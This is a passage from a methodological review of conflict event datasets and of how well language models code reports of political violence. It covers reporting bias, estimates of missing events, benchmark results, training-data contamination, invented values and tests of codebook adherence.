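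The researchers also compared five municipalities near Bogotá with five far from it and found no sign that the remote ones had worse data. This is weak evidence against an urban skew, because all ten had at least five attacks in CINEP's records, and a place with many attacks has many chances of getting at least one into the news. The yes-or-no measure is also lenient, since a municipality with 20 attacks counts as a match if a dataset has one of them, or even a different attack that CINEP missed. The test can't fully separate missing attacks from misplaced ones, because an attack recorded in the neighbouring municipality can look like an omission in one place and a false alarm in the other.

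### The mobile-phone dispute

Uneven reporting can also create patterns that look like causes of violence. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, argued that mobile phones make rebellion easier because leaders can use them to coordinate attacks and monitor their members. They divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 km wide and compared phone coverage in 2007 with the violent events UCDP recorded in 2008. Coverage had reached 37% of the squares, and UCDP recorded violence in 3.3%. In the simplest model, coverage raised the estimated probability of violence in an otherwise average square from about 1% to 1.5%. In a model that compared squares within the same country, it raised the probability by nearly 300%.

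But phones also help witnesses reach journalists. If an attack in a valley without phone coverage never makes the news, the valley looks peaceful, and phones appear to cause violence that they only helped to report. Pierskalla and Hollenbach anticipated this objection. They pointed out that UCDP uses many local sources and that deadly events are harder to miss, and controlled for population and distance to the capital. They also found that the effect of phones was weaker far from the capital, where reporting bias should have made it stronger.

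Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested whether reporting bias can distort findings, using a military dataset that contains almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. He coded which attacks had appeared in the international news and found that those in areas with phone coverage were more likely to be reported. An analyst using only the reported attacks would conclude that phone coverage increased violence, but the effect disappeared in the full military data.

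No such record exists for Africa as a whole, so Weidmann devised an indirect test. Weidmann explains that an attack that kills 20 people will make the news with or without phone coverage. If reporting bias explains the result, the apparent effect of phones should shrink as the analysis moves from small attacks to large ones, and it did shrink in Pierskalla and Hollenbach's data.

In the appendix to their reply, *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*, Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2017) showed that the result of this test depends on a minor choice, which is the estimate of deaths used to rank events. The effect shrank when they used UCDP's high estimate, but not when they used its best estimate. Neither ranking separates small events well. By the best estimate, 161 of the events in 2008 had no deaths and 164 had one, so most of the order among small events is arbitrary.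 When they followed the same squares over three years, the effect was as large or larger for the deadliest events.

They also asked how much unreported violence would overturn their finding. They added invented attacks to squares without phone coverage, to stand in for unreported ones, and re-estimated the effect of phones. They did this at least 1,000 times for each assumed level of reporting. The table gives the share of runs in which the effect stayed above zero in the three-year model.

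| Share of attacks in areas without coverage that the data contain | Invented attacks placed where violence was likeliest | Invented attacks placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 85% | 97% | 89% |
| 80% | 93% | 79% |
| 75% | 86% | 66% |

To interpret the first column, suppose that an attack has a 57% chance of entering the data in an area with phone coverage and a 50% chance in one without. The data from areas without coverage then contain 88% of the attacks they would contain with coverage (50 ÷ 57). Hollenbach and Pierskalla concluded that bias seriously threatens their finding only if reporting in Africa was as poor as in Afghanistan, and even then only in some models. Their single-year models were more robust than their three-year model.

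The simulations make it less likely that reporting bias explains the whole effect, but an estimate that fell to a tenth of its original size would still count as "above zero". The simulations also can't establish how many attacks are missing from the African data. Weidmann's Afghan result is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it uses a nearly complete record. It shows that phone coverage can affect reporting enough to create a false finding, but it is not known whether that happened in Africa. In either case, a forecasting model trained on the African data would rate areas with phone coverage as riskier.

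### Estimating what both sources missed

When no complete record exists, the overlap between two incomplete ones can be used to estimate roughly how much is missing. Suppose newspapers report 500 attacks, a human rights group documents 400, and 200 appear on both lists. The newspapers reported half of the attacks the group documented. If they also reported half of all attacks, the true number is 1,000. The two lists contain 700 different attacks, so about 300 would be missing from both. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the overlap.

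The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an attack on one list is no more or less likely than any other attack to be on the other list. The urban skew breaks this assumption. In the next example, half of 1,000 attacks happen near cities, which both sources cover well, and half happen in remote areas, which both cover poorly.

| | True number | Newspapers | Human rights group | On both lists | Estimate |
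|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cities | 500 | 400 | 300 | 240 | 500 |
| Remote areas | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| All areas together | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 260 | 769 |

The lists are as long as before, but they overlap more because both contain the attacks that are easy to find. The combined estimate therefore misses 231 attacks. Estimating cities and remote areas separately solves the problem here, but only because each source is equally likely to record any attack within an area. If neither source can reach a valley, every estimate will omit the attacks there.

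Sources that specialise in different places cause the opposite error, an overestimate. In a hypothetical example loosely based on the Guatemalan case, 1,000 attacks are split evenly between urban and rural areas. Newspapers record 80% of the urban attacks and 20% of the rural ones, and interviewers record the reverse. Each list then has 500 attacks, but only 160 appear on both, so the estimate rises to about 1,560.

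Matching errors also distort the result. If vague place names cause an analyst to miss 60 of the 260 true matches in the table, the combined estimate rises from 769 to 1,000. The new estimate is correct only because the missed matches offset the earlier underestimate.

Political scientists have used the same logic in regression models that compare sources to estimate how likely each one is to miss an event. PoliSciData's *Machine Coded Data?* summarises a 2019 study that applied one such model to human-coded and machine-coded records and found that under-reporting affected both in similar ways. The model was first developed with reports from Agence France-Presse and the Associated Press. These models still need sources that can miss events independently of each other. Two newspapers that reprint the same agency story are effectively one source, and so are two language models that read the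 same archive.

### What better reading can recover

Language models could help most by reading text that nobody has time to read. UCDP evaluates about 50,000 news reports a year, from which its coders record 10,000 to 12,000 events. About 20% of its events for 2013–2016 came from sources other than the media. A model could read many more local newspapers, including those in languages the coders don't read, as well as reports from aid groups and photo captions. In one month of Associated Press planning notes, Shaver and colleagues found 65 relevant events, of which 25 were due to get photos or video but no written story. Most of these were protests, though, and photo archives added few events, equal to about 1% of the unrest on record in Myanmar and about 4% in Nicaragua.

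A model that reads more accurately could also place more attacks correctly. When several towns share a name, an article may mention a river, road or neighbouring village that identifies the right one. But if the reports give only the district, the correct answer is the district. Exact coordinates would be a guess and hide the uncertainty from anyone using the map.

More text can also make coverage less even. ACLED warns that adding sources may amplify their biases, and that social media users report more violence in cities because they live there. A model that finds 50 more attacks near the capital and five more in the hills makes the total more complete but increases the urban skew. Adding sources can also make violence appear to rise. When ACLED adds a source, its researchers also code the source's older reports so that the count doesn't jump. A project that uses a language model to code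 a thousand new outlets would have to do the same.

A language model cannot extract an attack that nobody wrote down. One of the journalists working with Shaver and colleagues reported that most political violence in the country occurred in remote rural areas, where victims did not report it. Recording those attacks requires field monitors or interviews, like those that documented rural violence during the war in Guatemala.

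## Language models scored against expert coders

A coder has to turn a report of an attack into the right event record. Most tests of language models on this task give the model one text at a time and compare its answer with an expert's. These tests don't cover finding relevant articles or deciding which of them describe the same attack.

### Sorting attacks by type

Brandt and colleagues, who developed ConfliBERT, tested it against three general models, Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on 37,709 GTD incidents from 2017 to 2020. Each model sorted the incidents into nine types, including bombings, armed assaults, kidnappings and hijackings. The team had fine-tuned ConfliBERT on earlier GTD incidents, while the general models worked zero-shot, with only the names of the nine types and no examples. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside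 a model.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT, fine-tuned | about 0.1 billion | 90% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5, zero-shot | 14 billion | 74% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2, zero-shot | 9 billion | 60% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1, zero-shot | 8 billion | 52% | 0.11 |

Llama's accuracy is much higher than its macro-F1, which gives hijackings the same weight as bombings. Its F1 scores for the nine attack types add up to about 1 (9 × 0.11), so at most one of them can be well above 0.5.

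ConfliBERT did best on bombings and kidnappings. Qwen came close to it only on those two types. All three general models did poorly on the rarest types, which were hijackings, hostage-taking in barricaded buildings, and unarmed assaults.

The team also compared running totals for each type of attack over the four years. The general models' totals for bombings were lower than GTD's, while their totals for the rarest types were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Errors that mostly go in one direction add up in a running total. For example, a model that missed a fifth of 400 bombings a month would be 80 short after one month and 3,840 short after four years. Gemma also left many incidents without any type. It assigned an average of 0.71 types per incident, compared with 0.96 in GTD, so it would have produced too few records even if every label had been right.

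These results show more about the value of training on GTD than about the value of ConfliBERT's design. When the team fine-tuned a Llama model of about the same size on GTD, it reached 76% accuracy, compared with 52% for the zero-shot Llama. The zero-shot models were not given GTD's definitions, so they had to infer the boundaries between types. They were also compressed to fit on ordinary research computers, which may have lowered their scores. ConfliBERT still has a practical advantage for projects that screen millions of articles, because it was about 760 times faster than Qwen.

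The test also used unusually tidy texts. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which re-examines seven political science studies, rebuilt the test and reproduced its published scores. The models read GTD's summary of each incident, followed by its note on the motive. GTD's staff write these summaries after deciding what happened, so the models did not have to deal with the contradictions and gaps in the original news reports. The rebuild also showed that the test had left out 448 incidents whose summaries did not open with a full date. These are only about 1% of the total and can't have changed the scores much, but nearly all were incidents that GTD could date only to a month.

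Zero-shot scores also depend on how researchers set up a test. Overos, Hlatky and colleagues (2024) warned in *Coding with the machines*, an early study of GPT and BERT models on rare events, that reliability varies greatly with the task, the prompt wording and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A single score for "GPT" or "Llama" therefore applies only to the model, prompt and settings tested.

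### Filling in a whole event record

Sorting attacks by type fills in only one column of an event record. Simon, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Abstractive Event Analysis of Armed Conflicts*, tested models on 14 columns at once. They took UCDP's records, found copies of the original news articles in public web archives, and built a dataset of 11,363 English articles called UCDP-AEC. For each article, a model has to give the two parties, the start and end dates, four levels of location and six figures for deaths. (LEMONADE, a similar dataset in many languages, draws on ACLED instead.)

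The researchers fine-tuned five small models on articles about events before 2021 and tested them on 648 articles about events from 2022 onwards. The best model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, exactly matched UCDP's entry for 78.5% of the death figures, 73.8% of the dates, 73.0% of the parties and 63.9% of the locations, an average of 72.3%.

No more than 64% of records can have been correct in every column, because more than a third had an error in at least one location column. If errors in the four groups of columns were independent, at most 27% of records would be entirely correct. The errors probably aren't independent, since a confusing article is likely to cause several at once, but a user who needs the correct group, district and day should expect to get all three much less than 72% of the time.

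Many of the answers do not appear in the articles. One article describes a gun battle between soldiers and "militants" in Pakistan's Khyber area, and UCDP's record names the militants as the Pakistani Taliban. A human coder knows this from following the conflict. A fine-tuned model can learn it from earlier records, but this method works badly for new groups. In about 5% of the test articles, the first party in UCDP's record had never appeared in the training records. Llama named that party correctly in 26% of these cases, and Flan-T5, a Google model, in 32%. The difference is only about two articles out of roughly 30, but both results are poor for a task in which new armed groups matter a great deal.

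Vague dates caused similar problems. In 8.6% of the test articles, UCDP's start and end dates differed, usually because the report used a phrase like "over the weekend" or "last week". Llama's accuracy on dates fell to 37.5% for these articles, and the models often gave a single day instead of a range. The models also relied too heavily on the publication date. When the attack happened on another day, Llama was right only 41.5% of the time. The invented report from Orlam, published on a Monday about a weekend attack, would have been difficult for both reasons.

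Models sometimes disagree with UCDP even when they have read the report correctly. In 7.3% of the records, UCDP's best estimate of deaths is zero, apparently because the coder doubted the report.

Simon and colleagues also removed the hardest material when they built the dataset. They kept only events with a single source and sources with a single event, so a model never has to separate five attacks described in one article or match two articles about the same attack. The dataset contains only 3.3% of UCDP's events. Syria accounts for 40% of the events in the dataset, compared with 19% in the full data. Brazil accounts for only four of more than 12,000, so a score of 72% on this sample doesn't indicate how well a model would code Brazilian gang violence.

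### When the test is in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model has already been exposed to the test material. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), this can happen during initial training, during fine-tuning or after release. Suppose a model codes 70% of unfamiliar reports correctly, but has memorized 30% of the reports in a test and codes 98% of those correctly. Its measured accuracy is about 78% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 98%), and nobody could tell from that score alone that the model would be less accurate on next month's reports.

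There is a clear risk that models tested on UCDP-AEC had already seen its articles during pretraining, because the articles come from archives such as Common Crawl, which developers widely use to train language models. Splitting the data by date kept the test events out of fine-tuning but could not rule out this earlier exposure. The test articles all date from 2023 or earlier, and Llama 3.2 came out in 2024.

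Language models may find tables of events especially easy to memorize. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models did better on datasets they had seen in training. The effect appeared in tables whose column names or values had a clear meaning. Conflict datasets fit this description, since their columns have names like "country" and "deaths" and their cells contain the names of real towns and groups.

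It is hard to say how much contamination raised the conflict-coding scores. GTD's incidents from 2017 to 2020 were online well before developers trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, yet both models scored badly, so availability alone evidently did not help them much. Contamination could matter more for the names of armed groups. A model might identify the Pakistani Taliban by drawing on general information about who fights in Khyber, as an expert coder would, or by reproducing the UCDP record of that battle from its training data. The score is the same in both cases, but only the general information is useful for coding a new attack.

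Researchers could test whether a model is recalling a known article by changing details in it, such as changing eight deaths to 13. A model that still answers "eight" is relying on memory. Researchers can also keep their test material offline. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises against publishing texts or labels until the experiment is over. It also advises taking any worked examples in the prompt from a separate part of the data, because including even a few test cases can inflate the score.

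### A trial of GTD's full workflow

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with GTD's staff, of two consecutive steps in a dataset team's work: grouping articles by attack, then filling in the details of each attack. GTD researchers Colon, Evans and Hayden had described the same trial in an interim report, *The Global Terrorism Database* (2024).

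For the first step, experts read 500 articles from February 2022 and sorted them into 371 sets, one for each attack. The researchers then had several programs sort the same articles. One was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, which compared articles two at a time and judged whether they described the same incident. In a second setup, it first split each article into passages, one for each attack. Another method grouped articles with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

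| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sets identical to the experts' (of 371) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTD's existing word-matching tool | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Embeddings | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole articles | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 105 |
| GPT-4o-mini, articles split by attack | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 203 |

Precision here is the share of articles in a machine-made set that belong there, and recall is the share of an attack's articles that the set contains. The best method reproduced 55% of the experts' sets exactly. For the rest, it left out an article, included a wrong one or missed the attack altogether.

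Embeddings made few false matches but found only half of the articles that belonged together. They are useful when a person is building the sets, because nearly every suggestion is right and the person can look for the rest. If nobody looks, a missing article may be the only one that gives the death toll or names the attackers. Colon and colleagues point out that GTD could also miss whole attacks this way and have no systematic way to find out.

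### Why digests cause merged attacks

Many of the errors came from digests, articles that report several attacks at once. Experts used 358 of the 500 articles, and each of the 371 attacks had 1.8 articles on average. That makes about 668 pairings of an article with an attack (371 × 1.8), so the average article they used described almost two attacks.

Suppose a weekly digest reports the massacre near Orlam and a roadside bomb in another district. A second article covers only the massacre, and a third only the bomb. A program that compares articles in pairs to find those describing the same incident could reasonably match the digest with both. If it then groups all matching articles, it records two attacks as one. If it can match the digest only with the second article, the bombing loses a source, and it would not be recorded at all if the digest were the only report of it.

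Splitting articles into passages addresses this, and it nearly doubled the number of correct sets, from 105 to 203. However, the trial allowed each article or passage to belong to only one set, which Colon and colleagues suggest may be part of the reason every method found fewer attacks than the experts did. Splitting can also introduce errors, for example if the date appears only in the digest's opening line and the program separates it from the attacks below.

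The opposite error, counting one attack twice, happens when articles describe the same incident in different terms. One report in the trial said that a man had attacked a vehicle in Barangay Palampas, in the Philippines, "on Sunday". Another placed the attack in Barangay Palampas, San Carlos City, on February 20. A program has to work out that the Sunday was February 20. Casualty counts also change between reports, and a program creates a duplicate if it treats the different numbers as evidence of two attacks. One early article reported five people injured, while a later one reported at least eight.

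Errors from merging and duplicating attacks partly cancel out in a total. If a program wrongly merges ten pairs of attacks into ten records and records ten other attacks twice, its monthly total is still correct, so checking that total against a human count would not reveal the errors.

Comparing articles in pairs also becomes expensive with many articles. A set of 500 articles has 124,750 possible pairs (500 × 499 ÷ 2), while a set of 13,000, roughly the number GTD's staff read in a busy month, has about 84 million. Colon and colleagues concluded in 2024 that splitting articles with a commercial model cost too much for routine use, and recommended embeddings as the practical improvement. Prices have changed since then, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of articles. A cheaper first filter that removes obviously unrelated pairs would avoid most of the comparisons.

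### Time saved by suggestions

In the second step, experts filled in nine details for each attack, including the location, target, weapon, perpetrator and numbers killed and wounded. They did half of the work alone and half with suggestions from GPT-4o-mini. To see how errors from the first step affected the second, the researchers replaced some of the experts' sets with flawed sets that the model had built.

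| Who built the set of articles | Average time without suggestions | With suggestions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 271 seconds | 260 seconds | 4% |
| Model only (flawed sets) | 233 seconds | 175 seconds | 25% |
| Experts and model built the same set | 220 seconds | 173 seconds | 21% |
| All sets | 236 seconds | 197 seconds | 16% |

Gu and colleagues report that suggestions cut coding time by 25%, but that figure is for flawed sets. The average saving was about 16%, or 39 seconds per attack. It was only 4% for sets that the experts had built and the model had failed to reproduce, which were presumably the harder cases. The times also varied widely, and the standard deviation for the flawed sets was about as large as their average, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

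Experts accepted 66% of the model's suggestions. They accepted 92% of its answers for the country and 79% for the number killed, but only 40% for the location, often because the model gave a region when the article named a village. In a report from Myanmar, it gave "Pale, Sagaing" where the experts preferred Einmahti village. GPT-4o-mini also lacked GTD's codebook, under which an assassination by bomb counts as an assassination. The model more often labeled such attacks bombings or armed assaults. The zero-shot models in the ConfliBERT test had the same problem.

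Experts who had not seen the model's suggestions matched them word for word about 55% of the time, no less often than they matched each other. Harmless differences in wording partly explain this low figure, and more lenient measures put agreement between 63% and 72%. Experts agreed with each other more when they saw the suggestions. The suggestions may have helped them find the right answer, or automation bias may have led several of them to accept the same wrong one.

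### Values that models invented

Articles often leave out facts that a dataset has a column for. An article may mention an attack without giving casualty figures, in which case GTD's coders leave the value blank. Gu and colleagues tested eight other models on 2,862 values and told each model to answer "NA" when a fact was missing. The experts judged that 726 of these values were not in the articles.

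| Model | Gave a value when the experts found none (of 726) | Answered "NA" when the experts found a value (of 2,136) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 18% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 64% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 75% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 1% |

Every model gave answers for most of the facts that were missing from the text. The models that did so least often also tended to overlook more facts that were in the text, so the models differ partly in how readily they answer at all. Mixtral almost never marked a fact as missing.

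Some of these answers may have had a basis in the article. If an article describes three attacks and gives a death toll for only one, a model may attach that toll to the wrong attack. A model may also infer "explosives" from the word "blast" where an expert wanted more definite evidence. But in the finished dataset, an invented death toll or perpetrator's name looks exactly like a real one, however the model arrived at it. Even a zero is invented if the article does not say whether anyone died, and a forecasting model will treat it as evidence that nobody did.

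A project can reduce the damage from invented values by making the model quote the words that support each value and leaving the field blank if there are none. Colon and colleagues suggest letting the model withhold answers when its confidence is low, or showing the coder a confidence score beside each answer. Both suggestions depend on the model's confidence being lower for values it invents, which researchers would have to test.

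### Rare events and false alarms

The articles in the GTD trial had already passed through several filters. Reports of political violence are rare in raw news, which makes a good filter look much worse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 articles are relevant, and a model finds 90% of them (its recall) but wrongly flags 3% of the irrelevant ones (its false positive rate). It would flag 180 relevant articles and 294 irrelevant ones.

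| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 38% of the flagged articles are relevant (180 ÷ 474), even though the model classifies nearly 97% of all articles correctly. False alarms outnumber correct flags because irrelevant articles are 49 times as common as relevant ones. To reach 80% precision with the same recall, the model could raise at most 45 false alarms, a false positive rate below 0.5%.

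The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of articles that are relevant. On a balanced sample, in which half of the articles are relevant, the same model has a precision of 97%. Users therefore can't estimate the number of false alarms in daily use from a published score on such a sample unless they adjust it for the real base rate.

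GTD's figures show how much filtering a project needs before people start reading. GTD downloads an average of 2.2 million articles a day, so a 3% false positive rate at that stage would produce about 66,000 false alarms daily. Keyword searches, duplicate removal and an older machine-learning filter cut this to between 10,000 and 13,000 articles a month. Staff still used only 16.4% of the 13,747 articles they read for April 2021, and 10.6% of the 10,711 they read for December 2020. At those base rates, the model in the example would have a precision of 85% for April and 78% for December.

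Colon and colleagues also trained a newer filter, based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on articles that their staff had already sorted. Its accuracy was 95%, compared with 54% for the existing filter. Experts used 72% of a sample of 500 articles that the new filter had judged relevant. The new filter is a real improvement, but if between 10.6% and 16.4% of articles are relevant, a filter that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 84% to 89%.

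False alarms mostly take up reviewers' time when people check every flagged article, but without that check they enter the dataset as events. In an earlier review, GTD's researchers found that a fully automated dataset recorded more than 900 successful assassinations of former President Obama.

### Better results on humanitarian interviews

Newer models have done much better on a related task. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the main need in each of 150 interviews with people in refugee camps, choosing among nine categories such as food, medical treatment and physical safety. They tested 46 model versions from six developers in April 2026. Each model read the full definitions and coded every interview seven times, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer.

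The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 0.922, and several others were close behind, including GPT-5.4 at 0.899. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.853. Of the 46 versions, 32 passed 0.80, a common threshold for reliable coding. The two expert coders agreed with each other at 0.938, and the researchers concluded that several models matched average human coders.

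The models did not quite match the two experts in the study. The experts disagreed on only eight of the 150 interviews, and a lead researcher settled those cases. If that researcher sided with one of the two each time, the average expert differed from the final answers in four interviews, while Gemini differed in about 11. This comparison favours the experts because most of the final answers were their own. The claim about average coders relies on the reasonable argument that aid workers usually code under time pressure and with little training, but the study did not test such workers.

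The task was also easier than coding political violence. The model had to assign one category to one person's answer to one question. Coding political violence also requires finding the relevant texts among thousands of irrelevant ones, deciding whether two texts describe the same event, and extracting dates and death tolls. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the interviews from the researchers' outlines. This avoided public datasets that the models might have seen in training, but it may have favoured Claude Opus 4.6, and real interviews are likely to be messier. KoboToolbox, the data-collection platform that ran the study, discloses that it offers AI coding in its own product.

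Even here, the weak points resemble those in the GTD trial. Physical safety, the category closest to political violence, was a disproportionate source of errors for 13 of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined in detail. They attribute this to how indirectly people describe threats. No model was consistently good at choosing "Other" when a need did not fit any of the main categories. Like the models that filled in blanks for GTD, these models tended to give a definite answer when none applied.

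### How far the tests lag behind the models

Most published scores for coding conflict reports are for older or smaller models than the best ones available in late 2026. The main GTD trial used an inexpensive model from 2024, and the tests on GTD summaries and UCDP-AEC used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. *JEV versus LLMs* extends the GTD test to newer models such as Qwen3.5-9B, which is also small. Other work addresses narrower questions. For example, *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) examines whether models follow written rules, and *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) examines how they perform on violence in West Africa.

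Current models are likely to score higher. In the humanitarian study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of 0.651 when it answered directly and 0.838 when it reasoned first. Better reasoning should help with tasks like working out which Sunday an article means, or which of three attacks a death toll belongs to.

In the GTD trial, however, larger models agreed with the experts no more often than small ones did. Seven of the eight alternatives to GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the same answer as the experts between 39% and 43% of the time. A better model had little room to score higher on this measure, because the experts matched each other word for word only 55% of the time and the standard prompt didn't include GTD's definitions.

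A fairer test would give a current model the codebook and a fresh month of unfiltered articles, and let one article count as a source for several attacks. Recent models can read hundreds of articles together, so they may be able to group reports without comparing every pair. Experts would need to code the same month independently, including the articles the model rejected, because the attacks it missed can only be found there.

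## Whether models follow the codebook

A model that labels a report of a roadside bomb "bombing" may have applied the codebook's definition or relied on the ordinary meaning of the word. Both produce the correct label, so accuracy can't show which one the model used. The difference matters when a codebook departs from ordinary usage or when its rules change. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that one dataset of American protests includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO, a coding scheme for international news, excludes them. A model that uses the ordinary meaning of "protest" for both projects will be wrong in at least one.

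### One hunger strike, three labels

PLOVER, a coding scheme based on CAMEO, has 15 categories for what one actor does to another. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* illustrates PLOVER's rules with a news report that the Algerian activist Salaheddine Sidhoum staged a hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. The correct label is PROTEST. The researchers also invented two variations of the report. If Sidhoum had only announced the strike, the label would be THREATEN. If he had ended it after negotiations, the label would be YIELD, which PLOVER treats as cooperation. All three sentences mention a hunger strike and the same two parties, so a program that matches keywords could label them all PROTEST, which is correct only for the first.

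The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,033 examples. They gave the models the label names alone, the names with short definitions, or an enriched codebook with worked examples and rules for borderline cases. The table shows the average macro-F1 of the four models.

| Instructions | Cooperation or conflict | Four broad categories | All 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
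| Label names only | 0.893 | 0.597 | 0.457 |
| Short definitions | 0.906 | 0.782 | 0.574 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.633 |

The models could tell cooperation from conflict almost as well without a codebook as with one. They needed it for finer distinctions, such as between promised aid, which is coded as an agreement, and delivered aid, which is coded as AID.

An earlier system built specifically for PLOVER scored 0.824 on the 15 categories. It uses statements that its designers wrote by hand for each category, and a decision tree that separately checks whether an action has happened or is still planned. Given a report that Indonesian students said they would stage mass demonstrations, it shortlists PROTEST and REQUEST, then changes the label to THREATEN because the protest is still planned. The decision tree applies this rule every time, while a language model can fail to apply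 it when the prompt is long. But someone has to rewrite the tree when the codebook changes.

### Changing the codebook but not the report

If a model applies the definitions, their order should not affect its labels. The researchers reversed the entries in the enriched codebook and ran 312 of the examples again. On average, 21.2% of the labels changed, or about 66 per model. Random variation can't explain this, because the researchers set the models to pick the most likely word every time.

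Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625 because the newly correct labels slightly outnumbered the newly wrong ones. Two teams could therefore use the same model and definitions, report nearly the same accuracy, and still disagree on a fifth of their records.

Two further tests changed the labels. In the generic-label test, the researchers replaced names such as PROTEST with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on, but kept the definitions. They scored the answers with weighted F1, which averages the categories' F1 scores in proportion to how common each category is. Models given the enriched codebook scored 0.519, while models given labelled examples but no full definitions scored only 0.152, so the models were using the definitions to some extent.

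The swapped-label test moved every name to a different definition. The definition of a protest, for instance, was named MOBILIZE, so a model following the codebook should have labeled the hunger strike MOBILIZE. Scores fell to between 0.064 and 0.191, depending on the type of prompt. In one case, the definition of a threat was named AID, but the model still used THREATEN for a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree.

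The researchers admit that in both tests they renamed the entries but left the old names in the general instructions and in some definitions. For example, the instructions still included a rule to label a protest making a request as PROTEST. A model that answered PROTEST may therefore have been following one part of a contradictory prompt, so the low scores can't show how much the models relied on the familiar meanings of the names.

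*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger swapped-label test, with ten rearrangements of the labels and 1,000 reports from BFRS, a dataset that sorts political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. Mistral 7B, a small open model, followed the moved definition in 13% of its answers and gave the original label in 21%. Another 65% matched neither, which suggests that the rearranged codebook mostly disrupted the model's coding. In a smaller test with one rearrangement and 200 reports, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the definition in 24.5% of cases and kept the original label in 45%. These tests partly share the same flaw, because Mishra and colleagues also left the text of the entries unchanged, and BFRS's entry for riots mentions violent political demonstrations by name.

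### Testing a model as a measuring instrument

Halterman and Keith treat a model with a codebook as a measuring instrument that researchers should test before they use it. Their method has five stages. Researchers put the codebook into a standard format, run tests that need no hand-coded data, score the model on a small hand-coded sample, analyse its errors, and fine-tune it if the results are still poor. Seven tests check whether the model follows the codebook. Halterman and Keith tried them on BFRS with small open models.

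| Test | What a model should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Use only labels from the codebook | Three of four models did well |
| Definitions | Name the category when given its exact definition | The same three did well |
| Examples | Label the codebook's own examples correctly | The same three did well |
| Order | Give the same answers when the entries change order | All four models changed some answers |
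| Exclusion | Apply an added exception only where it is relevant | Both models tested did poorly |
| Generic labels | Work from definitions when names carry no meaning | Both did worse than with real names |
| Swapped labels | Follow definitions when names move | Both did worse than with the original names |

For the exclusion test, the researchers added a note to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and added a sentence about supporting elephants to a report. The model should reject the category only when both are present. It has to answer correctly in all four combinations, so it can't pass by always ignoring the note or by rejecting the category whenever a report mentions elephants. Real codebooks contain similar, less absurd exceptions. BFRS, for example, normally excludes clashes with the police from its "riot" category. The test also avoids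 the main weakness of swapped labels, because nothing in the prompt contradicts the ordinary meaning of a word.

Halterman and Keith read a sample of Mistral 7B's answers to see what went wrong. One protest report used the word "rally" in its opening sentence, and the model chose RALLY, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Half of the 24 answers they checked for BFRS contained a mistake in meaning or reasoning. In one case, the human label was wrong.

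Fine-tuning Mistral on almost 21,000 human-coded examples raised its weighted F1 on BFRS from 0.53 to 0.82. The training took about seven hours on one consumer graphics card. The texts were summaries written by BFRS's own annotators, and such summaries are usually easier to code than news articles.

The higher score doesn't show that the model learned to follow the codebook. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data, with different settings, and then tested it on the rearranged codebooks. It returned the original label 29 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning, while the share of answers that followed the moved definitions did not measurably change. A small Llama model showed the same pattern. A fine-tuned model may therefore keep applying the old rules after someone changes the codebook.

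Showing the model similar reports that people have already coded has the same drawback. With 20 such examples in the prompt, Mistral's score on BFRS rose from 0.548 to 0.774, but taking the most common label among the 20, without using a language model, achieved 93% of that gain. Mishra and colleagues then swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism". The score under the new rules was 0.370 when the examples kept their old labels and 0.739 when they were relabeled too. A project that revises its codebook therefore also needs to recode the examples it shows to the model.

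### Rewording the prompt

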